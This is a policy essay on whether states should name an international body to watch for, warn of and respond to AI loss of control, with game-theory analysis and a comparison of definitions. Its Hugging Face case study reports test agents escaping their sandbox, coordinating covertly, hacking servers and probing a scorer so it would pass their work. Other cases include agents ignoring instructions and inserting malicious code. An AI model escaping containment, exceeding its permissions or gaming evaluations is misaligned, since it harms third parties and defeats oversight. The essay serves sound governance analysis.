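# Assigning Catastrophic AI Risk to a Designated International Body

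## What does it mean to own a risk, and does anyone own this one?

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that artificial intelligence causes harm on a very large scale, either because people misuse it or because they lose control of it. Companies, governments and international organisations all do some work on this risk, but no international organisation is explicitly responsible for watching for such a catastrophe, warning of it and responding to it. States could try to give that job to a named body without first founding a central global agency for AI. Whether that would work depends on what the job involves and how much of it others already do.

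A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. An AI agent is software that performs tasks by itself on a user's behalf, whereas a chatbot waits for questions or instructions (Global Issues, *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance*, 2026). Many agents today are frontier models given a goal and some tools, such as a web browser. An AI safety institute is a government office that tests advanced models and studies their risks, such as Britain's AI Security Institute or the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

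By the definition of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel), people have lost control of an autonomous AI system when they cannot count on being able to steer it, limit it or shut it down. An agent with internet access can reach servers almost anywhere, but a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the frontier models. The state where an agent does damage may therefore have no authority over the company that built it. The Panel's experts warned that a local failure could spread across organisational and national boundaries (UN Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together*, 2026).

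This has already happened on a small scale. In May 2026, agents from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website (The Brussels Times, *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, 2026). In June, another OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system (Görgen, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, 2026).

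### The five duties of an owner

The owner of a risk is the body that others expect, by name and in writing, to deal with it, and that they can blame if it does not. Expertise or interest in the subject is not enough. An owner may have up to five duties, and older fields offer an example of each:

- Watch, meaning gather and assess evidence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has done this for the climate since 1988.
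- Warn. After the *Titanic* sank, seafaring states agreed on an ice patrol for the North Atlantic. The US Coast Guard runs it and warns ships of every flag about icebergs.
- Convene states. Three months after the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011, the International Atomic Energy Agency brought ministers to Vienna to discuss what had to change in nuclear safety.
- Act when nobody else does. In a banking panic, a central bank lends to sound banks that can find no private lender.
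- Answer for failure. A state that launches a satellite is liable for the damage if it falls on another country. The Soviet Union paid Canada three million Canadian dollars after one of its satellites scattered radioactive debris there in 1978.

The same body does not have to hold all five, and a duty does not always require a new organisation. For the ice patrol, states gave an existing national service a written task and shared the cost.

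### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case to check these duties against is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems when agents in the test got out of their closed environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype for internal use only. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals of hacking tasks for the test.

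The research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which investigated at OpenAI's request, identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages through an improvised channel, about 700 of which took part in the attack (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

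OpenAI first said that the agents attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. METR and Redwood read the agents' logs and concluded that the agents could already produce answers, and had attacked mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked, so that it would accept those answers as honest work. The correction matters for the duty to watch because nobody could have made it without access to OpenAI's records.

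Early signs appeared around the end of May, when an OpenAI team saw agents using the message channel and going online without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided the test could continue, Axios reported. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's own security team detected and stopped it. The FBI also knew of the intrusion before OpenAI understood its own part in it, according to Paganini's (2026) summary of a Reuters investigation.

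Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. An internal alert followed on 19 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible and said so publicly on 21 July, thirteen days after the main attack began. OpenAI complained of "several inaccuracies" in the Reuters investigation without naming them, but the dates in its own August report, which Forlini set out, also show that Hugging Face noticed the breach before OpenAI did.

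The incident was not a catastrophe, and Hugging Face contained it within days. Public authorities reacted at very different speeds:

- The European Commission heard from OpenAI before the public did. So a senior official told reporters on 31 July, in a report by Foo (2026). The same was true of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which had just disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests.
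- The US government met the leading AI companies in early August to discuss a framework under which they would submit new models for review 30 days before release. It chose not to publish the framework, Fortune (2026) reported.
- In California, an official of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the state's AI safety law, SB 53, according to Mission Local. The state's attorney general announced an investigation all the same, and Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena later in August.
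- The Panel published a brief on the incident on 21 September, two months after OpenAI's disclosure.
- The EU's AI Office sent both companies formal requests for information, which became public in October.

Australia fared worse with its own incident. OpenAI learned of the Medicare intrusion in August and told the government on 10 September, through a public mailbox, by Görgen's account. OpenAI is partly at fault for waiting. But no international office requires companies to report such incidents or can be expected to warn governments about them.

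### Who holds which duty today

The companies do most of the monitoring and nearly all of the early response inside their own systems, because they have the machines and the logs. Outsiders can examine only what the companies allow. Mission Local found, for instance, that METR and Redwood agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had investigated and repaired the failure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also plan their own standards body, whose tasks would include defining how companies report incidents.

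National authorities can investigate and punish only within their jurisdiction and only as far as their laws apply. In the United States, company executives signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House on 29 September. It recommends internal controls and outside audits, but no public authority receives the resulting reports, as Görgen, a critic of the arrangement, pointed out. US CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute test models under voluntary agreements, as OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes. The testing itself carries some risk. During the UK institute's cyber evaluations, two frontier models took 19 unsanctioned actions, including an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project, according to Pinsent Masons. The institute then contacted the affected parties itself.

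The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, comes closest to owning this risk. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can request information and access to a model for evaluation, and require measures to reduce risk. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover, or require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission. Access can extend to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Commission lists loss of control among the "systemic risks" that the rules cover (McNeil 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). Providers of models with such risks must report serious incidents to the Office without undue delay, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked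 German wiki* explains.

The Office has begun to use these powers. It found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and followed up with its formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on Euronews. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, and that these could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

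The law may not cover this kind of incident. The AI Act does not apply to "research, testing and development" of models that are not on the market, as MLex (2026) explained, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources argued that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption looks weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, than for the prototype, which did most of the damage and which OpenAI never meant to release. California has a similar gap, because SB 53 requires companies to report only incidents that happen outside an evaluation. Legislators in both places wrote their rules mainly with products in mind.

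The Office is also small and regional. It had 145 staff in July, 38 of them in its AI safety team (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Its strongest sanction, removing a model from the EU market, would not by itself stop an agent running on a company's servers in California.

International bodies have less power still. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, collects reports of AI incidents, largely from the press, and publishes companies' voluntary accounts of how they manage risk. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) links several governments' safety institutes and similar offices, which compare their testing methods. At the UN, the Panel assesses evidence but may not prescribe policy, and its remit excludes military AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance,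 a recurring meeting of states and others, first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will next meet in New York in May 2027.

| Duty | Nearest international holder | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | The Panel, the Network and the OECD | A right to see companies' models and logs |
| Warn | None | A duty to alert other states that an agent is out of control |
| Convene | The Global Dialogue | A way to call states together in an emergency |
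| Act when nobody else does | None | A body that must step in, with the staff and authority to do so |
| Answer for failure | None | A written task against which others could judge a body |

The UN Security Council can meet at short notice on anything its members consider a threat to peace, so it could hold an emergency meeting on AI. But nobody is responsible for deciding when an AI incident is serious enough to justify requesting one. The table also leaves out informal help, such as when security teams share information or governments telephone each other, which may matter a good deal in practice. Such help depends on people who happen to know whom to call, and Australia's experience suggests that people sometimes don't know or don't call.

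### Three routes short of a central agency

The usual model for a central agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which was founded by states in 1957 under its own treaty and sends inspectors to nuclear sites. To create a similar agency for AI, governments would have to negotiate and ratify a new treaty, pay for a permanent staff and let international inspectors into private companies' laboratories. Three other routes start from existing institutions.

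States could designate a lead body by naming an existing organisation, in writing, as the body responsible for loss of control and listing its duties. A resolution or a decision by the organisation's members might be enough, without a founding treaty. The lead body would coordinate others and fill gaps using the powers it already has, but it would not inspect anyone.

A narrow protocol could do the same by treaty. A protocol is a separate treaty attached to a convention, and it binds only the states that join it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in 2024. Framework conventions set general principles and institutions and leave detailed duties to later agreements. States could use a protocol to oblige each other to report a loss of control, for example. This route requires new treaty law, but only on a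 single subject, and it can build on the convention's existing institutions.

Governments could also give the Network an explicit remit for loss of control. Its members already employ people who test frontier models, whereas a diplomatic body would have to hire them. But the Network would still be a group of national offices, each with only the access that its country's law or its agreements with companies allow.

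## Why name one owner at all?

All three routes assign the job to a named body. Companies, regulators and safety institutes already work on catastrophic AI risk, so it isn't obvious that naming one owner would add anything. The argument for doing so is that when many bodies could deal with a danger, each has a reason to leave it to the others.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, respondents placed most of the responsibility for AI risks on the developers of general-purpose models and on those who govern them. For many risks, they also gave a moderate to high share to the businesses that deploy models, to infrastructure providers and to users. Sharing responsibility this widely can add layers of defence, but it can also create what the study calls an "accountability sink", where everyone is partly responsible and nobody takes the blame.

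### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes this problem as a game. Suppose that n bodies learn that an AI agent has escaped its developer's control. If at least one of them acts, say by raising the alarm, all n gain a benefit b. Each body that acts loses c, which is smaller than b. If nobody acts, they all get nothing. They choose at the same time, without talking to each other. Each body would rather act than have nobody act, but would prefer that another body act instead.

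Nothing distinguishes the bodies, so suppose that each acts with the same probability p. In equilibrium no body can gain by changing its behaviour, so acting and waiting must be worth the same. Acting is worth b − c for certain. Waiting is worth b if at least one of the other n − 1 bodies acts, and nothing otherwise. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, gives the condition as:

b − c = b × [1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)]

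This simplifies to (1 − p)^(n−1) = c/b, so each body stays idle with probability (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The chance that all n stay idle is that number multiplied by itself n times, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). If acting costs a tenth of the benefit, so that c/b = 0.1, the results are:

| Number of bodies | Chance that a given body acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 3 | 68% | 3% |
| 5 | 44% | 6% |
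| 10 | 23% | 8% |

The chance that nobody acts keeps rising towards 10% as the number of bodies grows. Each body can expect only b − c, which, as Diekmann pointed out, is no more than it could guarantee itself by always acting.

The game has n other equilibria, one for each body, in which that body acts and the rest wait. Once an owner is named, everyone knows which of these to expect. The others wait to avoid c. The owner knows they will, so it acts, because b − c is better than nothing. The chance that nobody acts falls to zero without any threat of punishment. The owner is no worse off than before, and the others now get the full b.

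Naming one owner works only if that owner gains more from acting than it loses. An international secretariat that accuses a powerful state's leading company of losing control of its AI agents may suffer badly for it, while most of the benefit goes to people elsewhere. In that case, the owner also needs money, protection or the prospect of blame for inaction to make acting worthwhile.

### How institutions differ from the players

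Experiments support only half of the theory. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but that larger groups more often had at least one volunteer, which contradicts it. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that this is the usual result.

Kopányi-Peuker put 648 people in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100 and had each person choose once whether to volunteer. Volunteering cost either 5 or 8 euros, and one volunteer was enough to secure 10 euros for everyone in the group. A third of the groups of three had no volunteer at the lower cost, and 59% had none at the higher cost. Every larger group had at least one. In the largest group at the lower cost, about 20 people volunteered when only one was needed.

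So the claim that institutions will neglect a risk because there are many of them is weak. The failures in groups of three may be more relevant, because few bodies have the skill and access to deal with an escaped agent. But students playing for a few euros are a poor proxy for governments.

Unlike the players, institutions can also talk to each other. Diekmann held that the game has a definitive answer only when the players can communicate freely. But talking takes time. *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie, 1994) showed that players who can watch each other must decide how long to wait for somebody else to go first, and that waiting itself makes them worse off. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment in which groups of three had two minutes to produce a volunteer. About 84% of the groups did, but roughly two-thirds of those succeeded only in the last moments.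 The main attack on Hugging Face peaked three to five days after it began, which leaves little time to negotiate over who should respond. States can have that negotiation before an emergency by naming an owner.

Institutions also differ in how well and how easily they can respond. Healy and Pate (2009), in *Asymmetry and Incomplete Information in an Experimental Volunteer's Dilemma*, retell Diekmann's example of three bystanders who see somebody drowning when only one of them can swim. Absurdly, in equilibrium the non-swimmers jump in. But in the experiment, when both players in a pair knew that one of them could help at lower cost, that player volunteered about 92% of the time. Naming an owner adds little where everyone can see who is best placed to act. The company whose servers run an escaped agent is plainly best placed to shut it down, but no body stands out as the one to warn other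 governments.

Some institutions may want the job. In an experiment reported in *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017), people could give up part of a 10-dollar bonus to help a group member who had received none. Between 15% and 36% were "let-me-do-it" types, who volunteered at the first possible moment. The share was highest when helping cost little and others in the room would learn who had helped. International organisations gain budget and prestige from new tasks, so they may well compete to hold meetings and publish assessments, which are visible and cost little. Raising an unwelcome alarm or taking the blame for a failure is less attractive. The present gaps fit this pattern, since several bodies monitor risks or convene meetings but none is required to raise the alarm, act or answer for failures.

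The game also assumes that one volunteer is enough. Stopping an agent that has copied itself to servers in several countries could take a developer, several hosting companies and several governments. Much of an owner's work would then be getting them to act.

### The case against a named owner

Once the other bodies rely on the owner, the response to an emergency depends on it alone. In the ten-body example, if the owner fails to act in 20% of emergencies and the other nine wait, 20% go unanswered, compared with 8% when no owner is named. The other nine would not wait if they knew this, because when the burden of acting is a tenth of the benefit, waiting is worthwhile only if they think the owner's chance of failure is below 10%. But a title can hide how weak the owner is. Governments that knew about a gap would at least stay alert, whereas governments that believed an international body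 was handling the risk might cut their own monitoring teams, even if that body had no right to examine models and nobody on duty at night.

Governments can also assign a mandate without funding it. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) note in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that Britain promised its AI institute £100 million over two years, which they estimate is less than major private labs spend in a week. An owner that depends on a few large contributors may hesitate to criticise them or their companies.

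Capture is a related danger. The owner would need data and expertise that the companies hold, and lobbyists would know which office to target. The digital industry's reported spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in the four years to 2025, to $175 million, according to Wilkinson and colleagues.

A bad choice may also be hard to undo. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, found that efficiency and political power favour centralisation, but warned that locking in an inadequate structure could be worse than fragmentation. If states choose a lead body for today's chatbots and agents, it may suit the systems of 2030 badly, and by then its staff and supporters will have reasons to defend it.

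Scattered bodies can also be underfunded or captured, and small ones may be easier to deprive of money. By contrast, naming one owner itself creates the risk that others will become less vigilant. States could reduce that risk by writing down what the owner cannot do and by requiring national authorities to keep monitoring the dangers themselves.

### The internet as a model

*AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) proposes an alternative to the new international institution that leaders of more than 30 countries suggested exploring in their September 2026 call. Komaitis worries that governments depend on the companies they regulate for the evidence they need to do so. He proposes building expertise in many places and connecting it through common standards, so that an evaluation done in London is comparable with one done in Nairobi. Brookings'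 *Network architecture for global AI policy* also favours several centres working in parallel.

His model is the internet, which no single organisation runs. The Internet Engineering Task Force develops technical standards, regional registries hand out blocks of addresses, and ICANN, a non-profit corporation, coordinates domain names and other identifiers. Internet security developed similarly. After the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988, the CERT Coordination Center opened in the United States, but it never became a world authority. Many other response teams formed for particular networks, industries and countries, and since 1990 a forum called FIRST has helped them share information.

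The usual reply is that distributed work can have a named coordinator, and this holds up well for the internet's routine functions, each of which has a named holder. A network operator in Kenya gets its addresses from the African registry, AFRINIC, and no other registry hands out the same ones. The internet therefore has several owners with narrow jobs, and a lead body for loss of control would have a similarly narrow job. Such an owner can fail, though. A legal dispute left AFRINIC without a working board from 2022, and a court in Mauritius put it into receivership the next year. Existing addresses kept working, but operators in Africa had no other registry to turn to.

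Emergency response is closer to loss of control, and no global body is responsible for it on the internet. When the Conficker worm began infecting millions of Windows computers in November 2008, nobody had the job of stopping it across borders. Microsoft, security researchers, ICANN and others formed a working group, which went public in February 2009 and blocked many of the domains the worm could have used to receive instructions. Volunteers came forward, as the experiments would suggest, but organising them took about three months.

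The Hugging Face incident partly supports Komaitis, because the victim's own security team stopped the attack. But OpenAI was slow to realise that the agents were its own. Komaitis concedes that AI is far more concentrated than the internet. Any network operator can disconnect its own machines, but only the developer or the host can shut down an agent at its source. His network would also need accreditation for its members and trusted channels for sensitive information, and somebody has to run those. His objection is strongest against a single institution that sets standards, verifies compliance and convenes states, and weaker against a body whose job is to keep the list of emergency contacts and make sure that somebody answers.

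### A new task or a new agency?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2026 that the world urgently needs something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, agreed with the aim but argued that a rapid response network among existing safety institutes was more urgent, because the atomic agency took a decade to create. The agency actually took about three and a half years, from US President Dwight Eisenhower's proposal in December 1953 until its statute took effect in July 1957, but that is still a long time for a technology that changes within months.

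An existing body would also cost less, because it already has staff and premises. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from past crises that governance works best when it can draw on existing institutions and monitoring. One of their examples is the Financial Stability Board, which governments created in response to the financial crisis of 2007–08 by enlarging a forum from 1999 and giving it a stronger mandate, without a treaty.

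The need for consent from the major powers may be the most important consideration. Wilkinson and colleagues argued in March 2026 that the United States had no incentive to constrain its AI industry through international agreements, and that China could not accept outside access to confidential model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. By August, the US government was discussing reviews of new models before release, but these would be American rather than international reviews.

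Advocates of an agency answer that trimming its mandate to suit the major powers removes what makes it useful. The owner needs inspections to learn more than companies and governments tell it, and enforcement to make a reckless developer stop.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to enforce rules without sending international inspectors into every laboratory. An International AI Organization would certify states that oversee their AI industries properly. Members would then ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified states, and could also deny those states specialised chips. National regulators would deal with the companies, which should ease fears about leaked secrets. Three years later, no such organisation exists. The plan would be hard to use against the United States, because few countries could do without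 products that contain American AI.

Some proposed agencies would lack such powers. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026), published by the National University of Singapore, calls for an agency that a coalition of willing states could start without a universal treaty. It would maintain evidence, support common testing standards and give governments a place to share information about frontier risks. An existing body could take on most of this work. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) lists functions from building scientific consensus to monitoring compliance, but leaves open whether new or existing institutions should perform them.

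The powers given to the designated body therefore matter more than its age. Without the right to inspect, it could still pass on warnings, convene states and be held accountable for how well it did this, as long as companies or governments reported incidents to it. But it would be unlikely to discover an incident they chose to hide.

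## How must loss of control be defined for a mandate?

An owner that cannot inspect companies depends on others to report problems, so those others need to know what to report. Officials can disagree about what should be reported even when they agree on the facts. After the Hugging Face incident, a Californian official judged that the hack fell below the state's reporting threshold. The OECD online monitor's entry *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) labelled the same hack an incident because it had already caused harm.

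A mandate's definition of loss of control has to establish which events trigger a duty, who decides that one has happened, and how much evidence they need. Researchers can work with a less complete definition because they may debate for years whether a model in an experiment meant to deceive anyone. A duty officer has only hours to decide whether to alert other governments.

### Hazards, incidents and harm thresholds

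A hazard is something that could cause harm, such as a model's ability to copy itself to new servers. An incident is an event, such as a model copying itself to a server without permission. A harm threshold is an amount of damage, such as 50 deaths, above which a duty applies.

The duty to watch needs a definition of the hazard, because its purpose is to find dangers before anything happens, while the duty to warn needs a definition of an incident. Harm thresholds suit more drastic steps, such as calling an emergency meeting of states, but they are a poor trigger for a first warning because adding up the damage can take weeks.

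The OECD uses slightly different definitions, in which a hazard is an event that could plausibly have led to harm and an incident is one that did. Its monitor can therefore record near misses as hazards, but a small data theft and a national blackout would both count as incidents.

### What the main definitions cover

Under the Panel's definition, humans have lost control when they cannot "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. The word "reliably" means that stopping a system once does not prove control over it, although the Panel gives no acceptable failure rate. "Autonomous" excludes software that only answers questions. Read strictly, "or" means that humans must have lost all three abilities, but a lawyer could argue that losing one is enough. OpenAI's agents ignored the company's restrictions and escaped their test environment, yet OpenAI could probably have shut them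 down if it had understood what was happening. In *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Panel called the incident a warning of one possible route to loss of control, which fits the strict reading better.

"Humans" is also vague, since it does not identify whose control has to fail. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) similarly complained that the definition of AI in the Panel's July report leaves out the people who develop and train the systems. That omission may not matter in a scientific brief, but a mandate has to make somebody responsible for reporting.

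The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the latest edition of a scientific review by experts from more than 30 countries, uses a much stricter definition. AI systems must "operate outside of anyone's control", and regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". Gruetzemacher (2026) adopts this wording in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. The 2025 edition required "no clear path to regaining control", which left it uncertain whether the definition covered cases where recovery was possible but slow and expensive. The 2026 wording includes them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the older phrase, and covers both AI systems that undermine human control and people who passively give it up.

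According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. The Code covers risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". As quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), it also lists possible sources of these risks, including deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes in a model's goals. The Code defines loss of control as a hazard, so companies can use the definition to determine what to assess before anything has gone wrong.

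Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, proposed a graded scheme. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, distinguish three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

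A review of 130 works found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. It puts the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion. This is the inflation-adjusted value of the $1 billion threshold that a 2011 US government assessment used to classify a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. The same assessment used a threshold of only $100 million for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, which could have put the line at about $140 million instead.

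The scheme is meant to measure severity and persistence separately, but Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both. A failure that ends in an hour is therefore rated as persistent as an equally expensive one that lasts a year. All 12 scenarios cost at least $30 billion, so none is an example of a deviation. The grades are still useful, because an owner could have a different duty at each one.

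American state laws come closest to setting numerical thresholds. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. Companies must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. They normally have 15 days to do so, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

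New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, set the threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. Amendments agreed when the governor signed it that December largely copied California's definitions but gave companies 72 hours to report. Neither state has publicly explained why the threshold for catastrophe should be 50 people rather than 20 or 100.

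### Three cases

The table applies these definitions to the Hugging Face incident, a model that deceives its testers without doing damage, and a gradual handover of decisions to AI. In the handover, companies and governments might let AI systems make more and more of their decisions until nobody can check the systems or manage without them, although no single event marks the change.

| Definition | Hugging Face incident | Deceiving testers | Gradual handover |
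|---|---|---|---|
| The Panel | Only if losing one of the three abilities is enough | Unclear, because the testers can still stop the model | Possibly, but with no clear date |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No, because recovery was quick | No | Yes, once reversing it is extremely costly |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, as a risk to assess | Yes, because deception is a listed source | Partly, because the listed sources are mostly model behaviour |
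| Stix and colleagues | Deviation | Deviation at most | Outside the scheme |
| SB 53's reporting rule | No, because nobody was hurt | Not in a test designed to elicit deception | No |

The damage at Hugging Face was far below every monetary threshold. Scientific American reported that the intruder accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and that the company had found no changes to its public models. If the owner's duties began at $1 billion in damage, this incident would not have triggered them.

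The definitions also place responsibility on different parties. The EU Code makes the developer responsible for dealing with a deceptive model before release. Under SB 53, the developer has to tell the state only if the deception happens outside such a test and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an emergency that would require governments to respond, but a designated body that waited for it would start work when recovery was already extremely costly. At the other extreme, a US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which Stix and colleagues quote, includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions. A body using that definition would receive reports of trivial failures, such as a chatbot writing 600 words instead of 500.

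Gradual handover does not fit a reporting duty, since there is no particular day on which to report it. It could instead come under the duty to watch, for instance through a yearly assessment of how many essential services could still run without AI.

### Capabilities or behaviour?

Drafters can base a duty on a model's capabilities or on what it has done. A capability threshold allows action before any harm occurs. The simplest substitute for measuring capability is training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (*International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025) found proposed treaty thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. The EU AI Act uses 10²⁵ to identify models with systemic risk.

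Compute is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to loss of control. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Panel, named three conditions that could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue that goal and an environment that allows it. Compute roughly indicates capability, but not the goal or the environment.

Tests measure capability more directly, but they have problems too. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of eight properties, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. Three raters judged whether each study measured the right property, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. No study did well on the last criterion. Uuk and colleagues called loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning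 that there is some evidence for it but with serious limitations, not that the risk is small.

Reviewers disagree about what the tests have found. Uuk and colleagues, who covered models released up to mid-2025, concluded that the evidence leaned against models having situational awareness, the ability to use information about themselves and their circumstances. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that leading models were starting to show instances of it reliably. If specialists can disagree about this after months of work, an official should not have to settle it overnight. A model's capabilities are therefore a reason to monitor it, but a duty to warn should depend on behaviour that somebody can check in a system's records.

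### Does the system's intent matter?

*The Missing Boundary* (2026) proposes a definition that does not depend on intent. Let sₜ be the state of the environment at time t, aₜ the agent's action and A(sₜ) the set of actions that its operator has authorised. Let Δ(sₜ, aₜ) be the resulting change in the outside world. The agent is out of control if, at some time t, no safeguard interrupts the change and:

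aₜ ∉ A(sₜ) and Δ(sₜ, aₜ) ≠ ∅

Loss of control here means that an agent did something it had no permission to do, and that this had an effect others can observe. An investigator can check both without guessing what the agent wanted. OpenAI's first explanation of why its agents attacked Hugging Face turned out to be wrong, so a reporting duty that depended on motive could have produced a wrong or late report.

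This definition is weak because it lets the operator decide which actions are authorised. An operator who permits an agent to do anything can never lose control of it under this definition, however much damage the agent does. A mandate should therefore also treat actions as unauthorised if the law or the owner of the affected system forbids them.

Intent matters more once the response begins. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental loss of control, such as when many trading agents interact too fast for people to intervene, from adversarial loss of control, in which a system works against the people trying to stop it. Automatic circuit breakers may be enough for an accident, but an adversarial system could leave dormant copies of itself on other machines, which responders would have to find before restoring normal service.

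### Near misses, misuse and unreleased models

*The Missing Boundary* excludes attempts that a safeguard blocks. That makes sense for an experiment on what causes loss of control, but an owner using the same definition would miss some of its best warnings. If an agent gets through four safeguards and the fifth stops it, other developers with only four would want to know. But companies' filters may block so many minor violations that reporting them all would make the serious ones hard to find. A workable rule would count a near miss only if the last safeguard, or luck, prevented an outside effect.

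Misuse can also turn into loss of control. A criminal might tell an agent to break into banks and then find that it no longer obeys. Until then the agent is under somebody's control, so it doesn't meet the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s test for loss of control, but the bank and its government cannot tell the difference from outside. The report also notes that some people might deliberately direct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they think the system deserves fewer restrictions. Even the Hugging Face case is mixed, since OpenAI had told its agents to attack computer systems, though not the one they attacked. If reporting depended on the cause, each authority could reasonably think that the case belonged to another. The police and the owner can divide the work after the warning has gone out.

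As the Hugging Face incident showed, rules written for products can miss models that are still in testing. Companies fairly object that reporting what happens in their laboratories could expose trade secrets, and that having to report every failed test might lead them to run fewer tests. A mandate can meet most of this objection by leaving out misbehaviour that stays inside the test environment, unless it was a serious near miss. It would still cover an agent that reaches somebody else's computer, because the harm to the victim is the same whether or not the model was on sale.

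### What experts agree on

Experts agree more about how to set thresholds than about where to put them. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 experts in autumn 2024, and 166 rated at least some of 98 statements. Most participants thought neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that outsiders should be able to verify them. They wanted different kinds of threshold for different purposes. They agreed that a company that crosses a threshold should say so publicly and inform the main parties concerned.

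Participants disagreed about how to justify particular thresholds, how many there should be and what role compute should play, though they widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable. The survey did not directly ask whether thresholds are a good idea, but some participants volunteered that they might not be. For the designated international body, the agreement on disclosure is probably the most useful result, because a duty to report does not require agreement on what to do next.

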